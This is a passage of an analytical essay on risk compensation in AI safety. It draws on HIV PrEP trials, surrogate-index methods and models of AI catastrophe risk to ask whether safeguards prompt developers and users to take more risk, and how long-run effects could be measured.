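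Newer collections have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts of failures by AI agents can't show how common the failures are or how well safeguards work, partly because people seldom report a safeguard that held. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to compare incidents with use, but its series on banned accounts has no data for 2023 and only an estimate for part of 2024. It also notes that incidents get more coverage when AI attracts attention and less once AI becomes routine. If reporting declines this way, a safeguard could appear to keep working long after people had started taking more risk.

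Some harms never become incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. Increasing reliance on AI could cause many such harms.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases also lack activity logs and details of the systems and tools involved. Developers have much of this information about their own systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Such reports could make the count of harms more complete. To estimate a response, researchers would still need to know how much people used each system and when its safeguards changed. California's rules for self-driving cars come closest to requiring this information, because they cover use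 as well as accidents.

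## Can compensation be estimated before the long run arrives?

A funder choosing between safety projects this year can't wait ten years to see how AI developers respond, and there is too little historical data on AI for a regression. Researchers can still measure the early part of a response, compare people who know they are protected with people who don't, predict late outcomes from early ones, or ask developers what they would do.

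### Measuring the response itself

Researchers could look for compensation in everyday behaviour, which is more common than the accidents it leads to. For an AI agent, they could record the test results a developer requires before release, the permissions users grant, how fast the agent may act and how long it works unsupervised. Suppose 20% of users let an agent act without approval, and a safeguard raises this to 25%. By the formula used earlier for accidents, a study needs about 1,100 users in each group to detect the change, compared with 35,000 system-years in the accident example.

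Researchers estimate the final response by dividing the early response by the share that should have happened by then. In the worked example, the lab's capability C rises from 10 to 11.03 in the first year. With a half-life H of three years, 20.6% of the response happens in year one, so the full response is 1.03/0.206 = 5. C will end at 15 and the hazard index, C/S, at 15/25 = 0.6, which is 20% above its starting level. With a different H, the same first-year figure would give a very different forecast.

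| Assumed half-life | Share of the response in year one | Predicted final C | Predicted long-run index | Compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 12.1 | 0.48 | 3.5% lower |
| 2 years | 29% | 13.5 | 0.54 | 8% higher |
| 3 years | 21% | 15.0 | 0.60 | 20% higher |
| 6 years | 11% | 19.5 | 0.78 | 56% higher |

A second year of data is enough to rule out a half-life of one year, but not to tell three years from six unless researchers can measure C to well within 1%. C should rise by another 0.52 if H is one year, 0.82 if it is three and 0.92 if it is six. Researchers therefore have to learn the half-life from earlier cases in which somebody tracked the response until it was complete. There are almost no such cases for AI agents. For instance, the Claude Code data on automatic approval cover about five months of use.

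The method also assumes a smooth response. A lab that releases a new version every three years shows no change in year one, so dividing that change by any share gives an estimate of zero. Growth that would have happened anyway causes an overestimate. If half of the first-year rise had nothing to do with the safeguard, the estimated full response is twice as large as it should be.

Researchers then have to convert behaviour into harm, which the Volvo trials couldn't do. Epidemiologists often can, because they have models of how infections spread. Bollinger, Stover and colleagues used one in *The cost and impact of male circumcision on HIV/AIDS in Botswana* (2009) to study a plan to circumcise 80% of men, assuming that circumcision cuts transmission from women to men by 60%. In one scenario, half of the newly circumcised men went back to riskier habits. New infections still fell below the level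 expected without the programme, but by less than if nobody's behaviour had changed. The "half" was an assumption that a measured response could replace. AI has no comparably established model for turning hours of unsupervised work into expected accidents.

### Blinded and open trials

People can't respond to a safeguard they don't know they have, so a trial that hides it measures only the direct effect. If a second trial announces the safeguard, its result also includes whatever response has happened so far. The difference between the two results estimates compensation, provided that the trials are otherwise the same.

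HIV researchers have run both kinds of trial on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that people without HIV take to avoid infection. Many doctors and officials feared that people taking it would stop using condoms.

#### When nobody knew

The iPrEx trial gave either PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 transgender women and men who have sex with men in six countries. PrEP cut HIV infections by 44%. But Dunn and Glidden (2015) point out in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* that the usual comparisons in a placebo-controlled trial can't reveal risk compensation, because if taking part makes people bolder, it does so in both groups.

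Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, partly addressed this problem by comparing participants according to which pill they believed they were taking. After 12 weeks, 553 people thought they had PrEP, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 didn't know. Among people who had reported no condomless receptive anal sex at the start, those who thought they had PrEP were no more likely to begin (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). They had more partners than those who thought they had the placebo, but this was already true before anyone took a pill.

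The placebo group allows a cleaner test because anyone in it who felt protected was mistaken, so extra infections among them would suggest riskier behaviour. Their infection rate was 0.8 times that of people who correctly believed they had the placebo, but the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.8, so the data are consistent with a large behavioural response in either direction.

A bigger problem is that nobody knew during the trial how well PrEP worked. People respond to the protection they think they have, so participants had little reason to change their habits when their pill might be a placebo and even the real drug might not work.

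#### When everybody knew

*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports an open trial of 544 men at 13 English clinics. Half, chosen at random, got PrEP immediately, and the rest were to wait a year. Three men in the first group and 20 in the second became infected, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64 to 96%).

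Some results suggested a response. After a year, 21% of the men with PrEP and 12% of those waiting for it reported condomless receptive sex with ten or more partners. More of the men with PrEP were also diagnosed with another sexually transmitted infection, 57% against 50%. But they had more tests because they visited the clinics more often, and the difference in infections disappeared once McCormack and colleagues adjusted for this.

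Comparing iPrEx with PROUD gives a rough estimate of the compensation ratio r. Among iPrEx participants who had the drug in their blood, the reduction was 92%. If that is the direct effect, and PROUD's 86% is the effect including people's response, r is 1 − 86/92, or about 0.07, and PROUD's confidence interval puts it between −0.04 and 0.30. Using iPrEx's overall reduction of 44% as the direct effect gives an absurd r of 1 − 86/44 = −0.95, as if knowing about the protection had made people far more careful. It is more likely that people take a pill more reliably when they know it isn't a placebo. Even the estimate of 0.07 is rough, because people who take their pills regularly may differ in other ways from people who don't.

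PROUD also shows why open trials tend to be short. PrEP worked so well that in October 2014 the trial's steering committee had it offered to everyone still waiting for it. Once a safeguard is shown to work, researchers can't ethically keep withholding it, so the comparison ends before a slow response could appear.

#### Longer follow-up

van den Elshout, Wijstma and colleagues (2024), in *Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections*, followed 367 PrEP users in Amsterdam for a median of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, condomless sex with casual partners fell by about 8% a year. Other sexually transmitted infections were less common in the second and third years than in the first, and in the fourth they were at about the first-year level.

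The trend leaves out the visit at which people started PrEP, which weakens it as evidence against a slow response. At that visit the median was 6 condomless acts with casual partners in the past three months, and the median over the whole study was 10. A quick rise after starting, followed by a gradual decline, would fit these figures, but so would several other patterns, since there was no comparison group. A 2018 review of 17 earlier studies, with a median follow-up of only six months, did report more condomless sex among PrEP users.

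Withdrawing the protection is another way to test for a response. *Sexual Behaviors After PrEP Discontinuation Among HIV Serodiscordant Couples* studied couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other took PrEP until treatment had made the partner with HIV much less infectious. Condomless sex didn't change significantly when people stopped taking PrEP. By then their partner's treatment was protecting them, so this is weaker evidence than if stopping had left them exposed. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* found that condomless sex in such couples fell sharply in the month after PrEP was started. However, it changed little among people who had known about their partner's infection for at least three months, so the fall may be due more to learning of the infection than to starting PrEP.

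*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dakar that randomly assigned 500 women to an early or a later offer of PrEP. The women had a financial reason to compensate, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. Three to eight months later, those offered PrEP early were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with all of their last three clients. The final analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, and they may have overstated their condom use.

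Toh and colleagues add that compensation seems more evident in recent studies than in older ones, which would make sense if people respond more as they learn how well PrEP works. In that case, part of the lag is the time news takes to spread, and following one group of early users for longer won't capture the whole lag.

#### Is risk compensation the right frame?

Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, want HIV researchers to stop organising their work around risk compensation. They argue that many studies find a change in sexual behaviour and call it compensation without showing that HIV prevention has become any less effective. They also see a moral judgement in the worry about compensation, since people raised the same fear about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges, and often used it as a reason to withhold protection. They add that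 less fear and a better sex life are benefits too.

Their first point is right, and simple arithmetic supports it. Daily PrEP gives 96 to 99% protection, according to one model. At 96%, a user would need about 25 times as much exposure to cancel the benefit, so even a large change in behaviour leaves r small. The insurer's second check only halved the failure rate, so doubling the workload was enough to cancel the benefit. A change in behaviour therefore matters less when the safeguard is stronger.

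It also depends on which harm researchers count. PrEP doesn't prevent gonorrhoea, so any additional condomless sex raises that risk with no direct protection to offset it, although more frequent testing may reduce the spread. The response is still worth measuring, and Rojas Castro and colleagues themselves want studies of how PrEP changes people's beliefs about risk, including among people who don't take it.

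They also explain why the ideal trial doesn't exist. It would randomly assign people to believe they were protected or unprotected, whatever they had actually received. With HIV, this could mean letting people take risks because they had been falsely told they were protected.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early outcomes into one prediction of a late outcome, called a *surrogate index*. The method requires data from an experiment that has recorded early outcomes but is too recent to have late ones, and older records that contain both. Researchers use the older records to find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and background characteristics. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction between treated and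 untreated people.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, people with and without the treatment are comparable, as they are after random assignment.
- **Surrogacy.** Once we know someone's early outcomes and background, knowing whether they got the treatment tells us nothing more about their late outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in the experiment as in the older records.

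Early accident counts on their own violate the second assumption. In the older records, labs with few accidents in one year would probably have few in later years, because careful labs tend to stay careful. In the worked example, a formula based on the lab's good first year would therefore predict a lasting benefit, even though the hazard index is heading for 0.6. A lab that was always careful can have the same accident record this year as a lab that has a new safeguard and hasn't yet expanded.

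*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a simpler version that some companies use, called the "autosurrogate". It is the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. After one year the safeguard's effect on the index is −0.059, and no positive conversion factor can turn that into the true long-run effect of +0.10.

The prediction improves if the early outcomes include the response. Suppose researchers record the drop in the index on the first day, −0.100, and the rise caused by growing capability over the following year, +0.041. If older cases had a half-life of three years, their full rise was about 4.85 times the first-year rise. The prediction is then

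−0.100 + 4.85 × 0.041 ≈ +0.10,

which is correct. If the older cases had a half-life of one year, the multiplier would be 2 and the prediction −0.018, a small benefit. The surrogate index learns the half-life from the older records, so it makes the same error as the first method when those records come from a slower or faster field.

Surrogacy can also fail when early and late outcomes share a hidden cause, such as good management. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads researchers to overestimate the long-term effect. A treatment can also improve the early outcome but worsen the late one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

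Tests of the surrogate index in business are encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a commercial experiment in which estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies chosen for their effect on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked the method on past experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more short tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of long ones.

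That conclusion suits a company that can reverse a bad change to its website, but someone who wrongly approves a safeguard for a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Netflix could also learn from hundreds of past experiments, while AI safety researchers have far fewer safeguards with known long-run effects to learn from.

A safeguard also differs from many business experiments in that it stays in place for years. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by predicting each period from the one before it, up to the last. The relationship between periods can be estimated from the experiment itself, so the method relies less on older records. But it has to assume that this relationship will stay the same after the observed periods, and a big release in year three would violate that assumption.

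### Asking developers in advance

Nobody at the insurer wrote down what the managers would have done without the second check, but AI developers could keep such a record. Before a safeguard is finished, a developer would state what it expects to release by a given date, both if the safeguard works and if there is no safeguard.

Suppose the insurer's managers planned 30,000 claims a month with the check. Then r is 0 if they planned the same number without it, 1 if they planned 15,000 and 2 if they planned 10,000.

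Company release rules already contain part of such a forecast, because a company that promises to pause without safeguards is stating what it would do if it lacked them. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and loosened it in 2026, so these statements can go out of date within a few years.

HIV researchers have come closer to recording what people would do both with and without protection. In *Preparing for the Rollout of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*, Corneli, Field and colleagues (2015) described four risky situations to 799 women in Kenya and South Africa. Each woman said what she would intend to do if she were taking PrEP and if she weren't, so her two answers could be compared.

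It is hard to say how accurate such answers are. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* cites a French survey in which up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. The trials up to that point had found no such change. This is weak evidence that the respondents predicted badly, because participants in placebo trials did not know whether they had PrEP or whether it worked, as *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* notes, and the survey asked about people who would know. PROUD is a fairer test, and it did find a difference in one measure of condomless sex. A proper check would follow the same people from the survey until they were taking the pill, and would ask for probabilities, because "might" is consistent with whatever they later do.

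Developers also have reasons to misstate what they would have done. A company that wants credit for restraint will say it would have waited without the safeguard, while one that wants its safety research to look good will say it would have released anyway. An outside auditor could keep a developer's forecasts with and without the safeguard sealed until the date has passed, but only one of the two can be tested on that date. When a safeguard is late, the developer has to act without it for a while, and the auditor can compare what it does with what it said it would do.

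### A trial of one AI safeguard

To test a new filter that blocks dangerous commands from an AI coding agent, researchers could recruit companies that use the agent and agree in advance that the filter may be switched on without notice. They would randomly assign whole companies, because colleagues talk to one another. *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour* describes a much larger HIV trial that also randomly assigned whole groups. It covered 21 communities in Zambia and South Africa, followed residents for three years and planned from the start to look for risk compensation.

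The last column gives invented results after six months.

| Group | Filter | Told about it? | Dangerous commands carried out per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Off | No | 100 |
| Silent | On | No | 40 |
| Announced | On | Yes | 52 |

The direct effect is 100 − 40 = 60 and the offset so far is 52 − 40 = 12, so r has reached 12/60 = 0.2. As with the insurer, the comparison has to use totals, not rates per hour of use. No group is told about a filter it doesn't have, for the same reason HIV researchers can't run their ideal trial.

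People in the silent group may realize they have a filter, because they notice when an agent's commands fail. Researchers should regularly ask them whether they think they have one, as researchers did with the pills in iPrEx. If people in the silent group guess correctly and become less careful, the estimate of r will be too low.

Meanwhile, the researchers would record what users allow: the share of sessions without approval, the hours the agent runs unattended and the number of important systems it can reach. With data from enough earlier safeguards, they could combine these measures into a surrogate index. For a first trial, it is more honest to report results for a range of half-lives. If half the response takes six months, r will end at 0.4. If it takes a year, r will end at about 0.7. If it takes two years, r will end at about 1.3, and the filter will eventually do harm.

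Waiting until the end of the first year would barely narrow this range, since the predictions for all three half-lives fall between 58 and 62 dangerous commands a month in the announced group. After two years the predictions are about 63, 71 and 78, which a large trial could tell apart. Nobody has to go unprotected for that long, because the researchers can switch the filter on for the delayed group after six months and keep comparing the silent and announced groups, which differ only in what they know.

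The trial can't detect the developer's own response, because if the filter leads the developer to release a more capable agent, the companies in every group get it. So before the trial begins, the developer should give an auditor sealed forecasts of which model and which default permissions it will offer in one year and in two, with and without the filter. The researchers could then estimate the added risk by testing both versions of the agent on the same tasks, though they would have to use an older model to approximate a version the developer never built.

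The first trial of this kind would have to use another product's half-life or report the whole range. If the researchers kept measuring until the response levelled off, the next trial could use the half-life they found.

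## Which time horizon should decide whether safety work reduced risk?

The time horizon should run until the danger ends, because whether a measure prevents an accident depends on all the risk that builds up until then. Short studies can miss people's response to the measure. The long-run effect describes risk after that response is complete, and by then the danger may be over.

In the running example, the hazard index falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then climbs towards 0.6. The accumulated hazard changes by −0.09 over five years and +0.22 over ten, where one unit is an index of 1 lasting for a year. The safeguard therefore slightly lowers the chance of an accident if the danger ends after five years, but raises it from 39.3% to 40.7% if the danger lasts ten.

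The two effects balance at 6.9 years, or 2.3 half-lives, so how long the danger lasts matters only relative to how fast the response is.

If the danger never ends, an accident is certain to happen eventually, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard changes only when it happens, shortening the average wait from 20 years to about 18.

These figures assume that a given index is equally dangerous in every year. Suppose instead that three quarters of the danger in a five-year period comes in the last ten months, when the systems are most powerful. By then the lab has made about two thirds of its response, so the safeguard raises total risk by 3% instead of lowering it by 4%.

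### Models in which the danger ends

Some recent models count risk only during a limited period of rapid AI progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a period that ends when AI surpasses top human experts, the same period as in his model of racing labs. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group.

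Gan divides the danger into two kinds. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. A lab that moves up quickly has more step hazard per month, but for fewer months. The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × exp(−safety knowledge).

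A year of safety research adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan chose 1.03 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the catastrophe probability from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess at what strict regulation could achieve.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase risk, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would extend the period to 30 months and raise the catastrophe probability by 5.4 percentage points.

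The model assumes that the danger ends with the period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, so the period ends when the hazard is highest. One more month at the final rate would raise the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to over 92%. Gan also finds that delaying development late in the period can look better if danger continues afterwards, because the extra safety knowledge keeps protecting people.

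### Does development speed respond to safety in these models?

If a rule fixes how labs divide their computing power, the speed of capability progress doesn't respond to safety knowledge. Gan's equation for capability progress doesn't include safety knowledge, so the compensation ratio is zero by assumption.

If a rule instead caps the monthly hazard, the lab goes as fast as the cap allows, so better safety research lets it go faster. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months. The delay would be 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

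While the cap is what limits the lab, better safety research can still reduce total risk by getting the lab through the dangerous period sooner. At Gan's cap, the chance of catastrophe is 39% over ten months and 63% over twenty. Monthly risk stays the same however good the research is, so looking only at monthly risk makes it look like full compensation.

In the racing model, where labs choose their own speed, Gan also tests a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, but the risk still falls from 75% to 54%. Each lab chooses one share for the whole period, so it responds fully on the first day. Without a lag, the model can't produce a safeguard that helps at first and does harm later.

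Safety research can also make a pause last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same model to two rival countries that agree to pause. In its main example, they can sustain the agreement for about 19 months, or about 25 months if both do safety research that the other can verify. The research makes the pause more valuable to both countries and makes a secret advance less tempting.

### Growth that raises risk now and lowers it in total

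In a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner suggested that the world may be in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy it but too little wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if yearly risk depends on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each level and so less accumulated risk. In their numerical example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and rises for about 25 years, then falls as a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would immediately raise the yearly risk to 0.12%. But the world would skip ten years of danger, and its chance of long-run survival, about 65%, would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

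A ten-year evaluation of that leap would show 22% more accumulated risk. The benefit would appear only decades later, after yearly risk had fallen back to roughly its present level.

In the running example, the safeguard's benefit comes first and its harm later, because the lab's larger system stays dangerous and brings a safer world no closer. The result could change if the larger system did bring a safer world closer. For example, if the danger would last ten years without the safeguard, and the lab's response ended it five months early, that would be enough to cancel the safeguard's net harm.

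The growth result may not apply directly to AI. It requires yearly risk to fall towards zero eventually, since otherwise a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, and it assumes that risky and protective technologies speed up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, protection improves on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and this makes long-run survival impossible where it had been possible. A lab that responds to a safeguard by building a stronger system may be closer to the counterexample, because its response doesn't necessarily make the next safeguard arrive sooner.

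The result may also not hold if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point using philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball means disaster, and drawing faster brings it sooner without changing the chance that it comes up. The commenter also cited Wei Dai's argument that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than the unsafe kind and gets less effort, so slower growth would give people more time to work on safety.

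*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that faster growth may mean fewer dangerous years. But it argues that if transformative AI could come soon, spending several years on goals other than faster science might be quite valuable. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* also makes a more qualified claim than the 2024 version. It finds that some positive growth rate, possibly a high one, minimises total risk. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety, which implies a trade-off between them above it.

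### Choosing safety work with a long lag

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell advises preferring safety work with a long lag. As a check on this advice, the table shows how much the safeguard in the running example changes accumulated hazard at different half-lives. A negative number means the safeguard reduced total risk.

| Response half-life | Danger lasts 5 years | Danger lasts 10 years | Danger lasts 20 years |
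|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.22 | +0.71 | +1.71 |
| 3 years | −0.09 | +0.22 | +1.14 |
| 6 years | −0.26 | −0.19 | +0.44 |
| 10 years | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

A longer lag is better in every column, as Trammell says. But if the danger lasts 20 years, even a half-life of six years leaves the safeguard doing net harm. (If compensation were only partial, the safeguard would reduce risk in every case.)

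A safeguard can also come too early. If a five-year dangerous period begins five years after the safeguard, the lab will have made over two thirds of its response by the time the danger starts. The change is then +0.31 instead of −0.09. People who think most of the danger from AI lies ahead should therefore ask how much of the response will have happened before it arrives.

Further safeguards can extend the protection. Suppose a new one raises safety work S by a quarter every three years, and the lab keeps moving towards the capability it prefers. Total risk then stays below the no-safeguard level for almost 12 years, compared with 6.9 years for a single safeguard. The additional years, about five, help if the danger ends in that time. But each new safeguard is added to a more capable system, and the index just after each of the first five is 0.40, 0.40, 0.43, 0.47 and 0.51.

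It is hard to know in advance which AI safeguards have long lags. The 2026 pauses suggest that the lag is very short when a model is finished except for its safeguards. The lag is probably longer when the developer would need new data centres or several years of research to respond. A long lag makes the eventual effect harder to measure, so following Trammell's advice means accepting more uncertainty about whether the work succeeded.

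### Limits on capability and better information

Suppose a rule like the cap Trammell suggests kept the lab's capability in the running example at its old level for five years after the safeguard arrived. Accumulated hazard over ten years would then change by −0.59 instead of +0.22, and the safeguard would not do net harm until about year 18. A temporary cap can therefore be enough if the danger is also temporary.

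This assumes that the lab expands no faster after the cap ends, although it may have been accumulating computing power during the cap and could use it to catch up. Gan finds that catching up can even reduce risk. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. But if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk.

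Caps are also hard to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner and its rival has less time to react. The agreement in the paper's example lasts 19 months, while the AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

Better information can reduce risk even without a cap. If the lab has overrated its safeguard and is heading for a capability of 17.5, correcting the mistake lowers its target to 15 and the long-run index from 0.70 to 0.60. A commenter on Trammell's post suggested publicising how little a safety project has achieved whenever people believe it achieved much more. But an honest evaluation may show that a system is safer than its developer feared, and the developer may then expand even though nothing has become safer.

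### Accident probability and welfare

Trammell's advice assumes that the only goal is to maximise the chance of survival, but people also want the benefits of the technology. In his model, the lab with k = 0 fully compensates for a doubling of safety work, so its chance of survival stays the same, but its expected benefit rises from 0.74 to 1.47. Similarly, an insurer that fully compensates for its second check makes as many bad errors as before but decides twice as many claims.

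Full compensation therefore doesn't make safety work worthless, as long as the extra use is valuable. But the extra risk may fall on other people, as Peltzman thought it did on pedestrians.

When compensation more than offsets the safety gain, people have to weigh the benefits against a higher risk. In the running example, the lab's own expected utility eventually rises from 12.1 to 13.7, even though an accident is more likely. The lab values life without the technology at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. Someone who gets the same benefits but values life without the technology above about 38 ends up worse off.

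How much risk is worth accepting also depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. If the planner's risk aversion is above 1 on economists' usual scale, they accept very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, they accept much more, and the growth rate matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. At that level, the gains from faster growth shrink over time, while the loss from extinction is permanent.

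The time horizon matters for benefits as well as risk. In one policy Gan studies, a lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original AI development schedule, a year late, and puts all its spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. But customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the lab's services over a two-year horizon and 13% of it over a five-year horizon.
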